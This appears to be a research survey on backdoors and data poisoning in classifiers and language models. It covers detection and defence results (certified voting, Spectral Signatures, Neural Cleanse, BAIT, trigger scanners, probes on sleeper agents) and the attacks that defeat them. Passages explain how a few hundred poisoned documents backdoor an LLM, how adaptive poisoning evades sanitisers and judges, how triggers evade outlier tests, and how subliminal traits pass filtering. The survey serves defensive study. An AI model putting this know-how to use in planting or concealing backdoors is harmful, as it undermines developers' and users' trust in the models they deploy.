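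For defenders with limited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable family of functions is also efficiently defendable. They also prove that general Boolean circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Decision trees can be defended efficiently when inputs are uniformly random. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf that few inputs reach, and such a leaf is deep in the tree. The defender can therefore check the depth of the leaf that a suspicious input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

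### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training won't always remove a backdoor that a client can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can convert any network into one that has one more layer, computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more promising approach. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, a user picks a random number, say 42, and asks the program for 7 + 42 and 5 − 42. The answers should be 49 and 63, which the program then adds to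 get 12 (112 modulo 100). All three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 7 + 5 wrong.

The same idea works on a model when the true labels are close to a linear function of the input. To label a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through it and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs. Each point on its own is a typical input, where an accurate model is usually right. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries does not grow with n, the number of input features, whereas fitting a new linear model would require labelled examples in proportion to n. But small errors in the model can grow by a factor proportional to n.

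Goldwasser and colleagues also handle polynomial functions. When the labels are close to a function with a few large Fourier coefficients, such as a shallow decision tree, they can produce an entire clean model.

These guarantees require no trust in the model. The defender must check the model's average accuracy on a modest random sample and be right about the structure of the true labels. The second requirement is demanding, and the paper gives no guarantee for labels on photographs or text. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

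Randomised smoothing looks similar but is weaker against backdoors. It averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input, and an attacker can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably reducing average accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that smoothing neutralises backdoors that need only small input changes. Smoothing gives no guarantee if the attacker knows the noise level and uses larger changes.

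The self-correction method needs only queries, so it can be applied to a compiled program as well as to a stored model. It would make a backdoor from a malicious compiler harmless for tasks that meet the conditions, as long as the same compiler did not also build the correcting code.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certified voting defences counter poisoned data by limiting the influence of any one example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example affects one part and can change at most one vote. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the lower-numbered class.

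Suppose a road-sign system has 250 classifiers. For one photograph, 140 vote "stop", 96 vote "speed limit" and the other 14 are scattered. Each vote that moves from "stop" to "speed limit" reduces the margin of 44 by two. After 21 changes the count is 119 to 117, and "stop" still wins. After 22 it is 118 to 118. If "speed limit" has the lower class number it wins the tie, so the certificate is 21; otherwise it is 22. In general, the number of tolerated changes is

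⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

A certificate of 21 covers 21 inserted photographs but only 10 altered ones, because altering a photograph counts as removing the old version and inserting a new one, which may affect two classifiers. The defender doesn't need a clean dataset to calculate the certificate. If the votes come from a poisoned training set, the certificate means that any clean set within 21 insertions or removals of it would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, since clean training also produces mistakes.

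Levine and Feizi could certify at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The figure was nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, and 20 on German traffic signs. Poisoning 1% of a training set of 50,000 photographs would take 500 insertions, far more than the CIFAR-10 certificate covers. If the attacker can change only labels, the classifiers can all learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and the CIFAR-10 figure rises to over 300.

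Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, improved the certificates somewhat by using each example to train several classifiers in overlapping groups. This raised the share of certified images on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.87 percentage points. Much larger gains may be impossible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) seeks the exact number of tolerated label changes instead of a lower bound, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked data.

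Voting requires the same access as data sanitisation but flags nothing and removes nothing. It only blocks an attack, up to the certified number.

### What the theorems justify in a coverage table

Each result supports a table entry only together with its conditions:

| Result | Entry it supports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, signatures | Black-box detection: no efficient method works | One-way functions exist; attacker supplies the model |
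| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, random features | Weight inspection and black-box detection: no efficient method works | One hidden layer; attacker controls the randomness; hardness assumption |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weight inspection: no efficient method works | Honest models are obfuscated too; two cryptographic assumptions |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weight inspection: little better than chance | Fixed random first layer with strong compression; limits on later layers and inputs |
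| Khaddaj and colleagues | Data sanitisation: works only under a stated assumption | Defender has nothing but the dataset |
| Christiano and colleagues | Trigger detectable on arrival | Random trigger; very narrow backdoor; enough computing power |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | Blocked without detection | True labels have a suitable simple structure |
| Levine and Feizi | Blocked up to a calculated number of changes | Attack enters only through training data |

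The negative theorems show that some attack exists which every efficient detector misses. A plain "no" under weight inspection would overstate this result, because it would mean that detectors miss every attack. BadNets, for example, uses no cryptography, and only experiments can measure how often a given detector finds it. Good results on BadNets would not contradict the theorems. A table therefore needs two rows for backdoored weights, one for the attacks in the theorems and one for attacks like BadNets, because no single entry would be correct for both.

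Most of these guarantees are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as networks or keys grow. They don't give a detection rate for a network of a particular size, so a table shouldn't list them as detection rates.

The voting certificates give exact numbers, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that they cover backdoors only if the attacker cannot succeed without poisoning training data. Suppose a malicious compiler adds a branch to the road-sign system after the step that counts the votes. The classifiers still vote 140 to 96 for "stop" and the certificate of 21 is still correct, but the added branch makes the program report "speed limit".

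## Experiments on cleaning training data

Khaddaj and colleagues argued that anyone who cleans a training set must assume something about what poisoned data looks like. In experiments that test how often the usual assumptions hold, the same sanitiser can remove every poisoned example in one attack and almost none in another, often because the second attacker anticipated that sanitiser.

### Spectral Signatures

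Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a sanitiser that researchers still use as a standard comparison. It assumes that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups in a model's internal activations. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the training examples with one label, run them through the model and record the activations of a late layer. Each example i now has a list of numbers, rᵢ.
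3. Calculate the class average, r̄, and subtract it from every rᵢ.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Give each example the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. A defender who expects at most k poisoned examples in a class removes 1.5k.
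7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

Suppose ten training photographs are labelled "speed limit" and the layer has only two activations. Eight photographs are clean, with activations (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two are stop signs with a trigger and a false label, at (5, 1) and (5, −1). The class average is (1, 0). After subtracting it, the squares of the first coordinate add up to 44 and those of the second to 16. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so v points along the first. Each poisoned photograph scores (5 − 1)² = 16, while the clean ones score 0, 1 or 4. A defender who allows for two poisoned photographs removes three, including one clean photograph.

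If the poisoned photographs are instead at (1, 1) and (1, −1), among the clean ones, the sums become 5.6 and 16, so v points along the second coordinate. The clean photographs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) score highest, and the other eight tie. The defender removes those two and one of the eight, so at least one poisoned photograph remains.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is a limit on the variance of each group in any direction. When 10% of the class is poisoned, the required distance is about 7.7σ. At 1% it is about 24σ, so the guarantee covers a small share of poison only if it lies much further from the clean data.

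Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled photographs with a small mark to one class. In one run with 250, the attack success rate, which is how often the model gave marked photographs the attacker's label, was 74.2%. Cleaning left 57 of the poisoned photographs, but the rate fell to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned photographs. Cleaning removed every poisoned photograph in nine of the 16 runs in their main results, and accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 92% to 93%.

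These are very good results, but the method has drawbacks. It failed when applied to pixels instead of activations, so the defender has to train a model on the poisoned data first. With k = 250, it also discards 375 photographs from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to remove 250 poisoned ones. It would discard just as many from a clean dataset, so the defender doesn't learn whether the data was poisoned.

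*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method against poisoned images that resemble the clean examples of their class. The test used 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender already knew which class to check. The method flagged 135 images. A random selection of 135 would include about 17 poisoned ones on average, but the method caught none for most of the class pairs tested and about half at best. The activations of poisoned and clean images overlapped, as in the second version of the example above.

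Researchers have also applied the method to models of program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), all the attacks reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. At that poisoning rate, the guarantee requires a very large separation.

### Attackers who expect a sanitiser

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studies attacks designed with the defence in mind. These attacks try to make a classifier less accurate overall rather than plant a backdoor, so the paper measures their success by the error rate on ordinary test data.

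The defender used one of five sanitisers, each with its own idea of a suspicious example:

- it is far from the average of its class;
- it is far from that average along the line joining the two class averages;
- a model trained on all the data fits it badly;
- it lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- it is far from its nearest neighbours.

Each sanitiser removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. A sanitiser that ranked examples well could therefore remove most of the poison.

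The new attacks got past all five sanitisers. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron set of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Koh and colleagues also tried published attacks that had not been designed with defences in mind. None of these got through, so testing against them alone would have made the sanitisers look excellent.

All five look for examples that are unlike the rest. That works well for accidental errors, which are usually scattered, but an attacker can coordinate poisoned examples so that each one looks normal beside the others.

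The attacker in these tests had big advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were simple linear classifiers, so the error rates don't carry over directly to neural networks. The attacks also didn't work on every dataset. One raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but made almost no difference to a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Steinhardt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that two of the sanitisers, used together, prevent serious damage on those digits when so little of the data is poisoned.

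### A few hundred documents in a huge collection

Language models train on far more data than any of these classifiers. A joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of that data to poison a model. Such a requirement would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model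 size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

During fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained models to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

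They did not test a filter, but their results can be used to estimate how good one would have to be. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents like theirs. A filter with a true positive rate of 70% leaves 300, which is more than enough for the attack to work. To leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed, the filter has to catch 90%. False positives are a problem too. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and a filter with a false positive rate of 1% discards about 2.6 million clean ones.

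Documents full of gibberish would probably be easy to filter, so this attack may be less of a threat than its tiny share of the data suggests. Training on additional clean data also slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. The study leaves open whether such backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### A language model as judge

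Developers can also screen text by asking another language model to judge it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this screen. In the basic version, the judge reads 1,000 examples and lists any suspicious themes. It then flags every example in the whole dataset that matches a theme, and the defender removes them. The second version assumes an unrealistically well-informed defender. Instead of searching for themes, the judge receives a description of the actual attack, including its target and some sample text.

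Both versions of the judge can work very well. The basic judge flagged every poisoned example in a dataset with a known text backdoor, along with 6% of the other examples, some of which were harmful for other reasons. A simple count of unusually frequent words also caught every poisoned example, with no false positives. The informed judge caught every poisoned example in a dataset that gives a model a Hitler persona, and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the rest. It also caught all 1,035 examples in each of two reconstructed attacks that hide coded information in harmless-looking quiz answers, with no false positives.

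In all these cases, the poisoned text contains something a judge can point to, even if it takes inside knowledge to recognise it.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking text

Sometimes training data shows no visible sign of a problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a "student" copy of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with broadly harmful behaviour also passed on that behaviour through numbers.

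Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences and strict filtering. The teacher rephrased sentences such as a description of a microscope. A judge scored each new version from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the original, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained a word from a list related to the animal. A second judge disagreed with only about 2% of the accepted sentences. Even so, training on them raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effect was weak for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. When a dolphin-loving teacher rephrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

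Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, and earlier attempts to pass traits between different models had mostly failed. Draganov and colleagues built an attack, Phantom Transfer, that works between different models. The teacher favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom while writing short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed every answer in which the preference showed. Other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference.

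The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers, and the basic judge at most 1.2%. The basic judge also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so it was no better at finding this poison than picking answers at random. After each treatment of the data, Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, a model from OpenAI, and asked it for its favourites. The table shows how often it named the attacker's choice:

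| Treatment of the poisoned data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Spectral Signatures did not help. Rewriting every answer helped substantially for three targets but not for the United Kingdom. The classifier completely stopped one attack, but only a defender who already had labelled samples of the poison could build it.

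The low detection rates need two qualifications. First, the attackers had already used the same judge model to discard revealing answers, so the defender's judge was looking for what an identical judge had missed. This is a fair test against an adaptive attacker, but it shows little about how the defence would perform against a careless one. Second, the main datasets were entirely poisoned, as if a developer had obtained all the data from the attacker. In smaller tests, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

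Defenders have also tried changing how models are trained or inspecting the trained models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rephrasing the prompts in the data often failed, whereas a modified training method, "liminal training", suppressed the traits and kept much of the useful learning. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) used a form of weight inspection. They trained copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for the weight change that all the copies shared. This revealed hidden animal preferences that nobody had specified in advance. The method always finds some shared change, so a person still has to judge whether it is harmful.

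Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so the problem extends beyond preferences.

### Clean data can make poison work

Mixing clean data into a poisoned training set can backfire, even if Phantom Transfer weakens as the share of poison falls. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher instructed to answer only in German. All the prompts for these lists contained a trigger. The student never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts lacked the trigger, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present, and never when it was absent.

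A small image classifier behaved similarly. Its poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 that carried a trigger and were labelled 7. When Clarke and colleagues added the trigger to digits they had never poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect depended on the kind of clean data.

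Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger always appear together, so training can link the trait to either one. It tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

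L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model's behaviour on the task and on the trigger respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if the tasks match perfectly (q = 1). If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% however many clean examples the defender adds.

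Training a model on a new batch of data alone to see whether it misbehaves is not a reliable check, because the batch could pass and still create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set. In the number experiments, the effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the prompts. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from, such as templates, before mixing sources, but have not tested this.

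The language models in these experiments were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and almost all the training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from this method. Clarke and colleagues still got the German answers when they trained all the weights, but in most of those runs the effect faded with further training. They also trained all the weights of their digit classifier, which involved no subliminal learning, so LoRA can't fully explain why clean data helped the poison.

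### The trade-off between robustness and detectability

An attacker who uses more poison gets a stronger backdoor but also leaves more evidence. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measures both effects. It defines an attack's robustness as the attack success rate that remains after a defender has tried to repair the model. Detectability is the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

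Their detector examines the trained model, not the data. It first makes a repaired copy, using a few images known to be clean, and then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. For one simple backdoor, the results before any repair were:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
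| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Five poisoned images were enough to create a fairly effective backdoor that the detector could barely detect. But weak poisoning is also easier to undo. On CIFAR-10, repair lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point for a model trained on ten poisoned images and by nearly two for a model trained on 2,000. On ImageNet, the attack that was hardest to detect had a detection score of only 0.55 and a success rate of 46%. Repairing the model with a set of clean images 2.5% the size of the training set cut that rate to 2%.

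Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable, and concluded that researchers underrate defences by testing detection and repair separately. A defender can repair every suspect model as a precaution, which works best against the faint attacks that a detector misses. However, Lukas and Kerschbaum's evidence covers image classifiers with triggers. Phantom Transfer has no single pattern for such a detector to find, and nobody in these studies measured it on the same scale.

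The experiments on Spectral Signatures suggest a similar trade-off in the data itself. In the run described earlier, 250 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate of 74.2% before cleaning, and 57 of them remained afterwards. With 500, the success rate before cleaning was 89.8%, but only seven poisoned photographs remained after it.

### Inference and compiler attacks

None of these experiments included an adversarial input, a change to a running system or a malicious compiler. The judge's perfect score on a text backdoor and poor score on Phantom Transfer are therefore not evidence of whether cleaning data would stop ImpNet. The conclusion that it wouldn't follows from the pipeline argument.

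The closest experimental evidence comes from Lukas and Kerschbaum, who tested an attacker that controlled the whole training process and adjusted the weights directly. After repair, the backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time, and detectability was at most 0.66, a combination that none of their data-poisoning attacks achieved.

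## Experiments on inspecting trained models

A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to clean, but it can inspect the model file. It can read the parameters (the stored numbers) and the computation graph, which sets out the operations and how they connect. It can also run the model and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each input produces. Coverage tables often merge all three, although an attacker can change the graph without changing the parameters, or the reverse.

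### Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

A backdoor trigger has to push almost any picture into the attacker's class, so it works as a shortcut to that class. Making a model without a backdoor classify every photograph as "speed limit" takes a large change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that forces pictures into that class, then checks whether any class needs a suspiciously small one.

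The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m. For a picture x, the altered version is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

calculated pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays the same, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the detector looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the model, the loss is small when f puts x′ in class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures how much of the picture changes. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the change worked on more than 99% of the pictures.

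The search follows the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The defender therefore needs the model file and some correctly labelled pictures, but doesn't need the trigger or a trusted copy of the model.

The search produces one mask size per class. The detector then calculates

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A class counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

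Suppose a road-sign classifier has nine classes, with mask sizes of 14, 70, 78, 84, 90, 95, 101, 108 and 120. The median size is 90. The distances from the median are 76, 20, 12, 6, 0, 5, 11, 18 and 30, and their median is 12. The class with the smallest mask has an index of 76 / (1.4826 × 12), or 4.3, so the detector flags it. The class with the next smallest mask has an index of 1.1.

Wang and colleagues tested a detector on six infected models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. It gave all six scores above 3 and all their clean counterparts scores below 2. It always flagged the class the attacker had chosen, but it also flagged 24 uninfected classes, 23 of them in a face recognition model with 1,283 classes. Searching every class of that model took 5.2 hours, while an abridged search took 1.3 hours.

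### When the outlier test fails

An attacker can defeat the outlier test without hiding the shortcut, for example by using a larger trigger. If the infected class in the example needed a mask of 62 instead of 14, its index would be only 1.6. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed the backdoor when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14.

Infecting several classes also evades the outlier test, because small masks are then no longer unusual. Suppose four of the nine classes have masks of 12, 14, 16 and 18 and the other five stay at 90 or above. The median is still 90, but the MAD rises to 30 and even the smallest mask has an index of only 1.8. In the traffic-sign model, which had 43 classes, detection became very difficult when more than eight were infected. The search still recovered triggers for all the infected classes, so a person who looked at the recovered patterns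 might have noticed the infection.

Some backdoors affect only pictures from certain classes. Wang and colleagues detected one in a digit classifier by searching every pair of source and target classes. For a classifier with 43 classes, this method requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

The mask formula also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern laid over the image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that detectors built on this assumption fail when the trigger is a change of style across the whole image. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector that instead reconstructs the backdoor's effect on internal activations. The detector does not need the training set, and it compared well with published defences against several ways of adding a trigger.

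### Scanning language models for a target

Trying every possible target is practical for a classifier with 43 classes, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷ (about 3.4 × 10³¹) possible seven-token targets. Its triggers also consist of tokens, which cannot be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried four existing search algorithms on a model with a known backdoor, and none found the trigger or the target.

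Their own scanner ignores the trigger and reconstructs the target. Training on a fixed target text teaches a model that each token in it follows from the ones before. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that this link stays strong even when the trigger is absent. The scanner uses it as follows:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Add the same candidate token to the end of each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
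3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts, and follow the most likely continuations.
4. Flag the model if one continuation stays very likely whatever the prompt was.
5. Otherwise, repeat with another token until the vocabulary runs out.

For instance, a clean model continues differently after the word "Click" in an answer about national parks than in one about children's meals, whereas a backdoored model may continue with the same malicious link in both. The scanner has to try 32,000 starting tokens, which is feasible.

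BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models and six types of attack, against 0.61 for the five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted. ROC-AUC is the same measure as Lukas and Kerschbaum's detectability, and random guessing scores 0.5. It measures ranking, so it doesn't give the false positive rate at any cut-off.

BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it counts as black-box detection, although a defender with the model file can run it too. Its main weakness is that it assumes the backdoor has a fixed target output. Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out that scanners that look for consistent tokens are ineffective on source code, because code with the same meaning can be written in many ways. Their black-box scanner for code-writing models, CodeScan, requires the defender to specify the types of vulnerability to look for and supply relevant prompts.

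### Scanning language models for a trigger

Microsoft researchers took a different route. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can reproduce them, trigger included. This gives a scanner a short list of candidates to try. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
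2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

γA + δH + ζD

in which a lower total is more suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, where attention means the weight a model gives to one token when processing another. H is the uncertainty of the model's output, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. All three tend to fall when a real trigger is present, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and moves to a narrow range of unusual answers.

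The scanner needs the model file and some generic prompts. It does not need the trigger, the target or a trusted copy.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that produced a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. The clean models also went through only the fixed-sentence test, so there is no false positive rate for the insecure-code test.

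The misses came from steps 2 and 3. In some models the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings, and in others it was on the list but not among the ten best. The scanner benefited because many backdoors often respond to part of a trigger. In one insecure-code model it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could train a model to ignore such inexact triggers, but they did not test this.

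The scanner's task was also easier because half the examples in the training sets were poisoned. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, may not memorise the poisoned ones as thoroughly.

BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the same fixed-sentence models in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The new scanner detected between 67% and 100% across the four families. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of the models listed.

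Triggers that are topics instead of fixed strings seem much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment tested the idea behind step 1 with simpler sampling, and did not test the whole scanner.

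### Reading internal activations

Activations can also reveal a backdoor while it operates. A linear probe is a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave under a hidden condition. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Even probes built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts, which contained no information about the trigger, achieved this.

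The defender can build this kind of probe without knowing the trigger, but because it checks one prompt at a time, it can detect the backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives. It therefore suits monitoring a running system better than inspecting a model before purchase. According to the same paper, the result may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

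Other researchers look for the backdoor in the difference between two models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. One design, the crosscoder, learns from the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model side by side. The other learns only from their difference,

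Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(original)

for the same input.

Kumar fine-tuned a language model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt stated a particular year. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest. For the best feature of the difference-based design, all 125 contained the trigger, so its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 1.0 and its recall (the true positive rate) was 125 of 500, or 0.25.

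Kumar combines these into a score, F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best feature scored 0.40, the highest score possible, because under the 5% rule a feature can catch at most 125 of the 500. The rule therefore explains the low recall and part of the perfect precision. The crosscoder's best features scored 0.02 or less in all settings but one, where they scored 0.24, so using differences does appear to help.

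This method is not yet a usable detector. It requires the exact model from before the fine-tuning, and it would probably miss a backdoor that model already had. Kumar also picked the best feature out of thousands using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels. The study covers one backdoor in one small model and includes no model fine-tuned on clean data, so it doesn't measure how often the method would flag a harmless model.

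*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good separation in larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, whose backdoors switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers again knew the triggers. Some features that identified the trigger almost perfectly did not control the switch, so deleting a feature used for detection may leave the backdoor working.

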